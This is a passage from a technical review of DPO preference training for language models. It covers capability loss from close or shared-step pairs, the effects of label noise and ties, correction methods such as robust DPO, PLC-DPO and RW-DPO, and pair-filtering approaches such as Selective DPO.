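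Routing accuracy had already fallen by 8.6 points after 20 of the 180 training steps, and the types of error changed as training continued. When the margin reached about 3, the model gave an invalid label on 19.6% of requests, often inventing one such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". That share fell to 10.6% by the end, while the share of valid but wrong labels rose to 25.8%. Final accuracy ranged from 49% to 77% across seeds, so a single run could have greatly overstated or understated the damage.

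Yuan suggests that routing suffered most because its short labels are the least like the long prose in most of the chosen responses. Three tasks are too few to test this explanation. The study also has no run without the SFT term and no run with that term alone, so either the preference loss or the extra training on long answers could have caused the damage. The results come from synthetic pairs and one 4-billion-parameter model, with only 0.034% of its parameters trained.

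### Reward margin and logic

In Yuan's runs, routing accuracy recovered slightly as the margin grew from 3 to nearly 7. *The Viscosity of Logic* reports a more direct conflict between margin and capability, the correlation of −0.91 mentioned earlier. That correlation comes from 13 LLaMA-2-7B runs that differed only in $\beta$, which ranged from 0.0005 to 0.1, so it isn't evidence about close pairs.

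The measure of logic is also narrow. It uses three problems (two syllogisms and one ordering task), and the score is the model's log-probability per token for the right answer minus that for a wrong one. The paper describes LLaMA's logic scores as flat across values of $\beta$. A correlation can be strong even when the changes are tiny, because it measures how consistently two quantities move together, not how far. For Mistral-7B, the correlation between margin and logic was weakly positive, at 0.27.

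A mean score can hide failures on individual problems, even when there are only three. At $\beta=0.01$, Mistral's mean logic score was +0.04, which barely passes, but its individual scores were +2.38, −0.62 and −1.62, so it preferred the wrong answer on two of the three problems.

A separate experiment tested whether training at a higher $\beta$ does lasting damage. Across five seeds, Mistral's logic score averaged +0.29 after 200 steps at $\beta=0.01$, but −0.12 when those steps followed 200 steps at $\beta=0.02$. The paper concludes that the higher setting caused damage that the lower one did not repair. However, the second schedule was twice as long, and no run spent all 400 steps at 0.01, so the longer training could have caused the lower score. *Capability Traps in DPO* reports lasting damage to maths and formatting in a similar experiment on three models.

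### Solutions that share the same steps

Reasoning data comes closer to testing the claim, because of the shared steps described earlier. In *ChainPrune*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to solve problems step by step. They sampled 16 solutions to each of about 10,000 maths problems. In one recipe, the chosen response was the shortest correct solution, and the rejected response was either a correct solution at least 1.5 times as long or a longer wrong one.

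In one example pair, the problem is how much meat 24 hamburgers need if 8 hamburgers take 3 pounds. Both solutions divide 3 by 8 to get 0.375 pounds per hamburger, then multiply by 24 to get 9 pounds, in almost the same words. DPO pushes the probability of these steps up in the preferred solution and down in the rejected one.

The table compares the original model with DPO on this recipe's pairs, DPO with an added SFT term, and SFT on the chosen solutions alone. AIME and AMC are maths competitions, MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and LiveCodeBench tests programming:

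| Test | Original | DPO | DPO with SFT term | SFT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8% | 51.3% | 55.8% | 54.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 42.3% | 38.3% | not reported | 39.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 90.5% | 86.9% | not reported | 92.2% |
| MATH500 | 92.4% | 90.4% | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 31.3% | 17.0% | not reported | 33.4% |

Accuracy fell on all five tests after DPO. The largest loss was in programming, even though all the training problems were in maths. SFT on the chosen solutions did not lower the programming score, so their content alone can't explain that loss.

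Pan and colleagues attribute the decline to gradient entanglement. They tracked 1,000 pairs during DPO and found that both solutions became less likely in 75.4% of them, both became more likely in 21.2%, and only 3.4% changed as intended. In their view, the model loses good reasoning along with bad. The recovery on AIME 2024 and MATH500 after adding an SFT term fits this account.

This is the best available evidence linking shared content, falling probabilities and lost capability in one experiment, but Pan and colleagues did not train on pairs with fewer shared steps for comparison. Every pair also rewards brevity, and the average length of a correct programming answer fell from 3,961 tokens to 1,953 after DPO, so the model may have lost capability because it stopped reasoning too early.

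A rejected solution 1.5 times as long as the chosen one has a normalised edit distance of at least one third, so these pairs aren't nearly identical in wording. However, they share steps and the rejected response is longer, a combination that the gradient analysis predicts will lower the probabilities of both responses.

Some of the losses are small. On MATH500, DPO's loss relative to the original model is ten answers out of 500, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, although Pan and colleagues averaged scores over 16 attempts. The result did not replicate in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the same recipe. Its programming score stayed at 14.55%, its AIME 2024 score fell by less than a point, and its scores on AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 rose by almost two points.

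### An experiment that would settle the question

No published study appears to vary only the closeness of the paired responses and then measure general capabilities. *DCRM* (2025) provides some of the tools for such a study. It separately measures edit distance, the difference in log-probability under the reference model and the difference in reward, then combines them into one score. The score is highest for pairs that differ greatly in reward but little in wording and probability. By this score, two nearly identical responses can make an excellent pair if the small difference between them has a large effect on reward.

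A decisive experiment would keep the prompts and chosen responses fixed and change only the rejected responses. Each prompt would need four rejected responses, one for each combination of a wide or narrow rating gap and a high or low normalised CHES score. This would separate the effect of similar quality from that of similar content. It would also rule out differences between the chosen responses, which are the main alternative explanation for the results by rating gap.

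The four sets of rejected responses should also have the same average length and the same average log-probability per token under the reference model. Otherwise, larger gradients or the squeezing effect could produce the result. People would also have to check the labels and discard ties.

Researchers would then train a model on each set with identical DPO settings and several random seeds. They would also run SFT on the chosen responses alone, and DPO with an added SFT term for each set. During training, they would record the probability the model assigns to the chosen responses. After training, they would run the full GSM8K and MMLU tests, scoring answer formats both strictly and leniently, and measure judged quality separately.

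Larger tests can detect smaller losses in capability. If exactly one of two models is correct on 20% of questions, the standard error of the difference in their scores is about 1.2 points on the full GSM8K test and 3.2 points on 200 questions. The smallest loss detectable with the usual 80% probability is then about 3.4 points on the full test and about 9 points on 200 questions.

The possible results have different implications:

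| Result | Implication |
|---|---|
| Capability falls mainly with high CHES scores, and the SFT term prevents it | Supports the claim for pairs with similar embeddings |
| Capability falls mainly with narrow rating gaps, whatever the CHES score | Similar quality does the harm, not similar content |
| Chosen responses lose more probability with high CHES scores, but capability is the same | The second premise holds and the fourth does not |
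| Capability falls equally in all four DPO runs but not after SFT | DPO or its settings cause the loss, not closeness |
| Capability also falls after SFT alone | The chosen responses are at least partly responsible |

Even a clear result would not show whether removing close pairs from a real dataset helps preserve capability, because only some of the pairs in real datasets are close, and the others might offset their effect. Testing this would take three more DPO runs with the same number of updates: one on a complete dataset, one without the closest 10% of pairs, and one without a random 10%. If the last two models scored the same, removing close pairs would do no more for capability than removing random ones.

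## Wrong labels, ties and how they are corrected

A close pair can also do harm because its label is wrong. Wrong labels are hard to tell apart from ties, and from correct labels on pairs that the model finds difficult. In all three cases the model may fail to order the two responses as labelled. Swapping the labels, however, has a different effect in each case:

| Kind of pair | Example | Effect of swapping the labels |
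|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | The pencil answer ending in 94 has the "chosen" label | Corrects the error |
| Tie | Two equally good refusals | Replaces one arbitrary label with another |
| Correctly labelled difficult pair | A right and a wrong sum of an 8-digit and a 15-digit number | Creates an error |

The sum is one of several Argilla-7k examples that Gao and colleagues print, ranked by validation loss for Mistral-7B. It comes from around the 60th percentile, where adding more pairs starts to lower the win rate. All three examples from that range have correct labels. Of the three pairs with the highest loss, two look mislabelled. In one, a user asks for punctuation in a short phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected response only adds the punctuation, while the chosen one also describes the route at length. A very high loss may therefore indicate a wrong label, and a moderately high loss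 a hard task, but there are too few examples to tell how common each is.

### Why errors gather among close pairs

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater picks the worse response with probability $1/(1+e^{\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the true reward gap between the two responses:

| True reward gap | Reversed labels |
|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 50%, all arbitrary |
| 0.2 | 45% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 3 | 5% |

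If half of a dataset's pairs have a gap of 0.2 and the other half a gap of 3, about nine in ten of the reversed labels are among the pairs with the smaller gap. These gaps are in Bradley-Terry units, not rating points.

Ties also complicate published error rates, because two raters forced to choose between equally good responses can disagree without either being wrong. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) estimates that 20% to 40% of the labels used in alignment are noisy, meaning that they disagree with a more trusted judgement. If 40% of pairs were ties, and raters chose at random on those and made no mistakes on the rest, two raters would still disagree on 20% of all pairs.

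Even a correct label on a close pair may be of limited use. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of sampling UltraFeedback. Giving every pair equal representation produced the model that ordered unseen pairs best, but oversampling strong preferences produced the model that wrote the best answers.

### What a wrong label does in DPO

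DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model orders against their label, and the imbalance grows with the implicit reward margin. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to about 0.05 when the model's ordering matches the label with a margin of 3, and rises to about 0.95 when it contradicts the label by the same margin. A wrong label on a pair that the model orders correctly by this margin therefore gets about 20 times the weight of a correct label on a similar pair.

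A few errors can balance many correct labels. Suppose the model favours the truly better response by a margin of 3 in each of 100 similar pairs, five of which have the wrong label. The 95 correct labels have a combined weight of 4.5 and the five wrong ones 4.8, so the margin stops growing at about 3. If 15% of the labels are wrong, it stops at 1.7, and at 30% it stops at 0.8. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, derive the general rule. If a fraction $q$ of the labels favour one response, the margin that minimises the average loss is

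$$m^*=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Random errors shrink the learned preference, and they reverse it only when more than half of the labels are wrong. This assumes that the model treats similar pairs alike. A model that memorises individual pairs can instead learn each wrong label.

The correct margin for a tie is 0. A single label still pushes the margin away from 0, with an initial weight of 0.5, and only other pairs whose labels push in the opposite direction can bring it back.

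### How much noise DPO can withstand

Researchers measure the damage from wrong labels by starting with labels they trust and swapping some of them on purpose. In an early study, Gao, Alon and Metzler trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and to answer as a helpful assistant. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the correct labels and later judged the answers. They added noise in three ways: swapping labels at random, drawing them from the Bradley-Terry model, and adding random errors to the reward scores.

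When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the trained model's win rate against the SFT model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. DPO still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but at 50%, where the labels carry no information, the trained model did worse than the SFT model.

The three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same noise rate. This is surprising, because Bradley-Terry errors occur mostly in close pairs, where choosing the worse response should matter least, while random swaps affect clear pairs just as often as close ones. In this experiment, the number of wrong labels mattered more than which pairs were mislabelled. Strengthening regularisation with a larger $\beta$ generally did not reduce the damage, and strengthening it with more dropout (randomly switching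 off parts of the network during training) made the results worse.

### Is it all label noise?

If difficult pairs harm DPO mainly because their labels are wrong, swapping those labels should repair the damage. In the label-swapping test mentioned earlier, Gao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on Argilla-7k from easy to difficult pairs, with the labels of the hardest 40% swapped. The win rate still fell when training reached the difficult pairs.

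The result is evidence against the view that most of the difficult pairs are mislabelled, but many still could be. Swapping all the labels in the hardest group can reduce errors only if more than half of them were wrong to begin with, and it does not fix ties. If 30% were wrong, the swap would make 70% wrong. Argilla-7k is also the cleaner of the two datasets in the paper. UltraFeedback is known to contain wrong labels, and difficult pairs did more harm there.

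A more selective test had a similar result. Gao and colleagues used a reward model to score both responses in each UltraFeedback pair, then swapped the labels it identified as wrong. This raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral and from 18.2% to 19.1% for LLaMA-3-8B, differences small enough that they could be due to chance. Discarding the difficult half of the pairs helped far more, so wrong labels that a reward model can detect explain little of the harm. The reward model would miss errors that it shares with the original raters.

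### Correcting for a known error rate

Two methods adjust the loss without deciding which labels are wrong. Both need an estimate of the overall error rate $\varepsilon$. Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the DPO loss with the labels as given and $\mathcal{L}'$ for the loss with the labels swapped. Label smoothing, or conservative DPO (cDPO), mixes the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}+\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}'$$

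Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that this loss is biased. Averaged over random swaps, it does not equal the DPO loss on correct labels. They subtract the swapped loss instead and rescale:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}-\varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

At 15% noise this becomes $1.214\,\mathcal{L}-0.214\,\mathcal{L}'$. Suppose the model favours the truly better response by a margin of 3. The DPO loss is then 0.049 with a correct label and 3.049 with a wrong one:

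| Loss | Correct label (85%) | Wrong label (15%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.049 | 3.049 | 0.499 |
| cDPO | 0.499 | 2.599 | 0.814 |
| Robust DPO | −0.594 | 3.692 | 0.049 |

Only the robust loss has the same average as DPO on correct labels. The three methods also weight the gradient differently. The cDPO weight is the DPO weight minus $\varepsilon$, and the robust weight is the DPO weight plus $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. At 15% noise:

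| Margin in favour of the labelled order | DPO | cDPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.17 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.26 |

Label smoothing starts to push the margin back down once it passes 1.7. This makes matters worse on noisy data, because the wrong labels already hold the average margin down to 1.7, and smoothing lowers it further to 1.1. Robust DPO pushes harder towards the given label on every pair, including the mislabelled ones, but correct labels outnumber wrong ones, so the average update favours the correct preference.

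Robust DPO also increases the variation between pairs. In the simplified model that Chowdhury and colleagues analyse, it needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as much data as DPO on correct labels, which is twice as much at 15% noise and 25 times as much at 40%. The weight also never drops below 0.21 at 15% noise, so robust DPO keeps lowering the probability of rejected responses long after ordinary DPO has almost stopped. If the squeezing account is right, this could concentrate probability on the most likely outputs.

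Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses by training GPT-2 large to write positive film reviews, with 40% of 10,000 labels swapped. After 1,000 steps the average sentiment score was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. Ordinary DPO on correct labels also scored 0.99. They had first removed all pairs whose sentiment scores differed by 0.1 or less, so the test contained few close pairs and no ties.

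A single error rate for the whole dataset understates how often close pairs are mislabeled. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a dataset with 15% of its labels reversed overall may have 45% reversed among its closest pairs and 5% among its clearest ones.

### Learning which pairs to trust

Newer methods estimate each pair's reliability from the model's behaviour during training. *ROPO* (2024) alternates between training with a loss that weakens the gradients of highly uncertain pairs and filtering out pairs with a high training loss. It also samples new responses to make up for useful information lost with the discarded pairs.

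Qu and colleagues train a small second network to weight the pairs:

1. The network receives the pair's implicit reward margin and the sum of its two implicit rewards, and returns a weight between 0 and 1.
2. The language model makes a trial DPO update with these weights.
3. An automatic translator turns some prompts into Chinese and back into English. The updated model should order the responses to the reworded prompt as it did for the original.
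4. The network learns to give more weight to pairs whose updates make the model more consistent in this way.

The check in step 3 needs no trusted labels. Qu and colleagues tested their method by training Llama-2-7B on summaries and on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, with some labels swapped at random. GPT-5.1 then compared the model's answers with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the same noisy data. At 20%, 30% and 40% noise, their method won 62%, 61% and 61% of the comparisons on summaries and 65%, 74% and 41% on dialogues. It still led on dialogues at 40% noise, where it lost only about 17% of the comparisons and many were ties. Label smoothing lost to ordinary DPO in all six settings.

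On summaries with 20% noise, the network learned to give correctly labelled pairs an average weight of 0.72 and swapped pairs 0.33. On dialogues with 40% noise, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the method barely distinguished the two.

### PLC-DPO: clean, flipped or tied

Down-weighting a wrong label wastes what it could teach, since the reversed label would be correct. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, therefore divide each pair between three states, called clean, flip and tie. The method works as follows:

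1. It trains with ordinary DPO for a short warm-up, because the margins mean little at first.
2. It computes each pair's implicit reward margin, subtracts the running average and divides by the running standard deviation. Call the result $z$.
3. It gives each state a score. The clean score rises with $z$, the flip score falls with $z$, and the tie score falls as $z$ moves away from 0 in either direction.
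4. It converts the scores into three weights that sum to one.
5. It mixes three losses with these weights: the DPO loss, the DPO loss with the labels swapped, and a loss that pulls the margin towards 0.
6. It blends the result with ordinary DPO, relying more on the correction when one state clearly dominates.

With equal starting scores and all scaling constants set to 1, a pair with $z=2$ gets weights of 0.96 for clean and 0.02 for each of the others. At $z=-2$, the weight is 0.96 for flip and 0.02 for clean.

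This design has two limitations for close pairs. First, because the method subtracts the average margin, a negative $z$ does not always mean that the model's ranking contradicts the label. If the average margin is 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 counts as evidence of a flip even though the model ranks the two responses as the label does. Second, when the starting scores are equal, the tie weight is never larger than both of the others. It peaks at one third when $z=0$, where all three weights are equal, the method's confidence is zero, and the loss reduces to ordinary DPO.

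#### Results with 30% wrong labels

Cho and colleagues swapped 30% of the labels in two datasets, Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each. A reward model judged the answers against those of ordinary DPO trained on the same data, on three sets of prompts:

| Method | Nectar, original labels | Nectar, 30% swapped | ORPO-mix, original labels | ORPO-mix, 30% swapped |
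|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 50.0% | 72.3% | 50.9% | 69.5% |
| ROPO | 25.9% | 69.3% | 50.3% | 68.7% |

PLC-DPO was no better than DPO on the original labels. Its lead on noisy data comes at least partly from DPO getting worse, since DPO trained on the same wrong labels. ROPO did almost as well as PLC-DPO on noisy data but far worse than DPO on the original Nectar labels, so a correction method can hurt performance when few labels are wrong.

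Another test used a baseline model trained with DPO on the original labels. With 30% of UltraFeedback's labels swapped, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PLC-DPO won 61.9% of comparisons against this baseline, and one trained with ROPO won 56.9%. The test had only 80 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of roughly 5 points.

#### Results with 30% ties

To test ties, Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of UltraFeedback's pairs with pairs whose responses had exactly equal scores. PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% without added ties to 68.5% with 30%. RE-PO, a related method that treats labels as either clean or flipped but not as ties, reached 51.6%.

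The tie state probably doesn't explain this result. When a model trained on the original data scored the pairs, the average tie weight was 0.094 for the added ties and 0.084 for the others. The flip weight differed more, at 0.194 for the added ties and 0.127 for the others. A larger flip weight also weakens the effect of an arbitrary label, because the clean and swapped losses push the model in opposite directions.

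Human disagreement had a similarly small effect on the tie weight. In MultiPref, a dataset with several human judgements per pair, the tie weight averaged 0.081 for pairs on which the raters agreed, 0.090 where they were split and 0.100 where most called it a tie. The raters were unanimous on only 42% of these 10,461 pairs.

#### Which parts matter

Cho and colleagues removed one component at a time and trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback with its original labels. The figures are average win rates against DPO on four sets of prompts:

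| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 59.0% |
| Without the tie state | 57.6% |
| Without the running average and standard deviation | 57.5% |
| Weighting pairs by confidence only | 53.4% |
| Without the flip state | 51.6% |
| Without the warm-up and confidence blending | 48.9% |

Most of the gain depends on swapping labels and on waiting until the margins are informative. The tie state adds 1.4 points, a difference that could be due to chance, since it comes from a single training run. No version without the tie state was trained on the tie-heavy data, where it should matter most.

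### RW-DPO and the limit of one label

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, aim to leave most pairs alone. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a reliability weight $w$ between 0 and 1. If the model thinks the labelled order is right with probability $p$, the method takes the probability of seeing this label to be

$$w\,p+(1-w)(1-p)$$

A weight $w$ of 1 gives ordinary DPO, 0.5 makes the label uninformative, and 0 reverses it. Training alternates between updating the model and updating the weights. A penalty keeps $w$ at exactly 1 unless the model's ranking contradicts the label strongly enough. The method divides margins by their typical spread but does not subtract the average, so a negative margin always means the model ranks the two responses opposite to the label.

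In the language-model experiments, the threshold was 0.85 units of spread. By the paper's formula, the first update leaves a pair at full weight if the model contradicts its label by 0.5 units. A contradiction of 1 unit lowers the weight to 0.91, and one of 3 units to 0.60. With these settings the weight never falls below 0.5, so RW-DPO reduced the influence of suspect labels without reversing any.

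Luo and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every method. Suppose a pair's true margin $d$ is known exactly and its label is as likely to be reversed as not. The best possible test of whether the label is reversed still errs with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

This is the same formula as the Bradley-Terry error rate. At a margin of 3 the test is wrong 5% of the time, but at 0.2 it is wrong 45% of the time, which is close to chance, because one label on a close pair contains too little information. Finding every reversed label among 20,000 pairs would require all the true margins to be around 10 or more.

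More labels per pair would help, but close pairs need many. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, a single rater picks the better response with 95% probability when the reward gap is 3. At a gap of 0.2, a majority vote needs about 270 independent raters to be equally reliable.

Luo and colleagues compared the corrections on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and three random seeds. Robust DPO and cDPO received the true error rate. The table gives win rates against DPO trained on the original labels, from a reward model that judged answers to 2,000 prompts:

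| Method | Original labels | 10% swapped | 20% swapped | 30% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | not reported | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | not reported | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO held up equally well, but neither was good at finding the wrong labels. RW-DPO lowered the weights of about 30% of the swapped pairs and 11% to 13% of the others, so at most half of the pairs with lowered weights had swapped labels. PLC-DPO spread its correction evenly, and swapped pairs received the same share of it as they would have if pairs had been chosen at random.

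The gains therefore can't come only from repairing wrong labels. Some of the pairs that RW-DPO marked may have had wrong labels before the experiment began. Both methods also limit the effect on training of any label that the model strongly contradicts, which could help even when the label is correct but too difficult for the model. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

### When a model confirms its own errors

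Methods that judge labels by the model's own margins can reinforce the model's mistakes. If the model learns a mistaken preference early, its margins will conflict with correct labels, and the method will then weaken or reverse those labels.

Cho and colleagues ran several checks for whether early mistakes compound. With 20% of labels swapped, they extended the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training. The method identified swapped labels about as well as before, and the average win rate rose from 71.0% to 73.6%. If early mistakes were compounding, the longer warm-up should have changed the outcome more. With the usual warm-up, the first fifth of training accounted for only 1.9% of the total correction.

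They also measured how well the flip weight singles out swapped pairs. A randomly chosen swapped pair had a higher flip weight than a randomly chosen unswapped one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This figure is based on weights accumulated over all of training. Luo and colleagues found an even spread, but they used only the final model, which may by then have learned many of the wrong labels.

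On pairs with their original labels, the flip weight also tended to be higher where a separate reward model disagreed with the label. The reward model disagreed with 22.9% of these labels. The same model judged most of the win rates, so the agreement shows that PLC-DPO shares some of the judge's preferences, but both could be wrong about the same pairs. In a smaller check with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, PLC-DPO still beat DPO, with win rates of 56.8% and 61.3% on two sets of prompts.

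Random swaps are also the easiest errors to overcome in training, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones for every kind of pair. Real raters can make the same mistake repeatedly, such as preferring longer answers. The model then learns the mistake because no training signal counters it.

Luo and colleagues simulated label errors tied to a feature unrelated to true quality. Using a simple linear model, they measured the angle between the learned and true directions of preference. The angle was 0.591 for DPO, 0.577 for PLC-DPO and 0.566 for RW-DPO, compared with 0.153 for training on correct labels. The corrections in PLC-DPO and RW-DPO removed only a small part of the error in direction.

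### No measurements of general capability

The experiments with these corrections measured win rates, reward scores or agreement with preference labels. They did not include MMLU, GSM8K or similar tests, so it is unknown whether correcting labels preserves general capabilities. Gao and colleagues report both kinds of result for UltraFeedback, but their table of benchmark scores leaves out the models trained with relabelling and label smoothing. It is therefore unclear whether either correction would have prevented Mistral's 10-point drop on GSM8K.

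## Filtering out close pairs

Filtering removes suspect pairs before training, whereas label correction keeps every pair and tries to fix the wrong labels. Filtering also handles ties, where neither label is right. The developer computes a chosen measure for every pair, drops the pairs on the wrong side of a threshold, and trains on the rest with the usual loss.

The threshold can be a fixed value or a share of the dataset. A fixed value, such as a minimum rating gap of 1.0, would remove just under a third of UltraFeedback's pairs. A share, such as the best half, removes 50% of any dataset, even one with no bad pairs. Which pairs are removed also depends on the measure used. A minimum rating gap would drop the pair of burglary refusals and keep the pencil pair, while a minimum edit distance would do the reverse.

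### Selective DPO

Gao and colleagues built their filter, Selective DPO, on the validation loss described earlier, which comes from six models trained on random halves of the dataset. They keep the 50% of pairs with the lowest average loss and train a fresh copy of the SFT model on them, from easiest to hardest.

The table shows the results on UltraFeedback. Arena-Hard is another test in which a judge model compares answers with a baseline's:

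| Model | Measure | DPO | Selective DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval win rate | 12.5% | 28.9% | 16.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Length-controlled win rate | 15.1% | 27.1% | 12.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena-Hard win rate | 10.4% | 17.0% | 6.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | AlpacaEval win rate | 15.5% | 25.3% | 9.8 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Length-controlled win rate | 18.2% | 24.9% | 6.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Arena-Hard win rate | 15.9% | 24.1% | 8.2 |

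The paper's headline gain of 9% to 16% is in percentage points of ordinary win rate. When win rate is corrected for length, the gain is 7 to 12 points.

Some of this gain may not come from the filter. Gao and colleagues took the DPO scores from another paper, so the two columns come from separate training efforts. They also chose 50% after measuring win rates on the same 805 AlpacaEval prompts, though with a different judge, which may have raised the final score slightly. Training settings also have a large effect. When they trained LLaMA on the same selected half with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, its win rate was 18.3% instead of 25.3%. The 9.4-point difference reported earlier is better evidence that the filter helps, because it comes from their own runs with one shared training recipe.

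The gain in judged quality did not carry over to tests with checkable answers. Compared with DPO on all pairs, filtering lowered the average over six such tests by 2.1 points for Mistral, 1.3 for LLaMA and 0.8 for Gemma, and raised it by 0.6 for Qwen. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised Mistral's average from 58.4 to 62.1, above the 60.5 it scored with DPO on all pairs. Most of that recovery was in GSM8K, where the stricter filter had caused a large drop.

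The kind of pair the filter keeps may explain some of this. Gao and colleagues print the three Argilla-7k pairs with the lowest validation loss. In all three, the rejected response is a rambling answer in a giggling, childlike voice, and the chosen one is plain and short. A model can tell the chosen response from the rejected one by tone alone. The pairs near the 60th percentile involve long addition, logical inference and translation from Japanese into Filipino.

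These easiest pairs resemble easy negatives, which are dangerous according to the squeezing account. The model also gave its own answers higher probability after Selective DPO than after ordinary DPO. Gao and colleagues count this as an advantage, but squeezing would produce the same result.

### The best share to keep depends on the model

The best share of Argilla-7k to train on rose with the size of the Qwen-2.5 model, from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 71% at 7 billion and 81% at 14 billion. A cut-off tuned on the smallest model would therefore discard about 1,200 pairs, out of 7,000, that are useful for training the largest.

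The three models mostly agreed on which pairs were easy, but how far down the ranking a model could go before the pairs began to make it worse depended on its size. This suggests a procedure that needs less compute, in which a small model ranks the pairs and the developer tunes only the cut-off on the large one. Gao and colleagues tried part of this by training a 7-billion-parameter model on pairs that 3-billion-parameter models had ranked. The smaller models' ranking helped, but slightly less than a ranking by 7-billion-parameter models.

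The best share to keep rises by about 8 percentage points each time model size doubles. If that continued, a model of around 70 billion parameters would need no filter on this dataset. But three data points are too few to trust the trend, and it can't hold where labels are wrong, since a larger model gains nothing from a pair that teaches the wrong answer. The best share also depends on the dataset. For models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Gao and colleagues kept 60% of Argilla-7k but only 50% of the noisier UltraFeedback. A percentage taken from one paper is therefore little more than a guess for another model or dataset.

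### Filters on the reward gap

Selective DPO needs six extra models. Filtering by the gap in reward-model scores needs only one pass of an existing model, but it selects different pairs. When Gao and colleagues divided pairs into easy, medium and difficult by validation loss, the three groups overlapped heavily in reward gap, GPT-4 rating gap and length difference.

Researchers also disagree about which direction to filter in. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that some earlier studies got better results from pairs with a large reward gap, and others from pairs with a *small* implicit reward margin. The two rules often conflict, because a clear preference can have a large gap on both. They combine them into a score called alignment potential:

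$$M_{AP}=\big|r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big|-|m|$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $m$ the implicit reward margin of the model about to be trained. The score is high when the reward model sees a clear difference that the language model doesn't yet make. In this table the first three rows are invented, and the last is an example from the paper:

| Pair | Reward gap | Implicit margin | Alignment potential |
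|---|---|---|---|
| Clear preference, not yet learned | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Clear preference, already learned | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Close in quality, model nearly neutral | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| The two models disagree | 6.2 | −5.5 | 0.7 |

In the last pair, the reward model scored a wrong answer above the correct one. Without the absolute values, the score would be 11.7, and the filter would treat this mislabeled pair as one of the most valuable in the dataset. The absolute values bring its score below the average of about 1.3, so the filter drops it. But the filter also drops pairs where the language model, rather than the reward model, is badly wrong, and the language model could learn from those.

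Huang and colleagues selected the top 40% of pairs by each measure and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT on each subset. Both models did best when trained on the pairs selected by alignment potential, ahead of those selected by either gap alone and a random 40%. GPT-4 also agreed with the labels of the selected pairs more often when the absolute values were included.

Selective DPO keeps the pairs with the *largest* positive margins, but it measures margins after training on other pairs, whereas Huang and colleagues measure them in the model as it stands. Despite the apparent contradiction, the two filters can agree: if a model lacks a preference at the start but can learn it easily, both would keep a pair that expresses it.

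Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, give a theoretical reason for preferring pairs with large reward gaps. Errors in the reward scores reverse some labels, which weakens the preference the model learns, much as in the earlier calculation with 5% to 30% wrong labels. Errors are less likely to reverse large gaps. Selecting large gaps also favours pairs whose errors exaggerate the preference, which strengthens the learned preference. This strengthening may not exactly offset the weakening, and if every remaining pair is perfectly separable, training can increase the margin without limit. Deng and colleagues therefore consider regularisation or early stopping indispensable.

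On UltraFeedback they found only a weak correlation between reward gaps and implicit margins. Many pairs with a large positive value on one measure had a strongly negative value on the other. Their filter asks for agreement. It trains a small model with DPO on a random sample, computes both gaps for every pair, converts each into a probability $p_i$ that the label is right, and combines them:

$$P=\frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i+\prod_i(1-p_i)}$$

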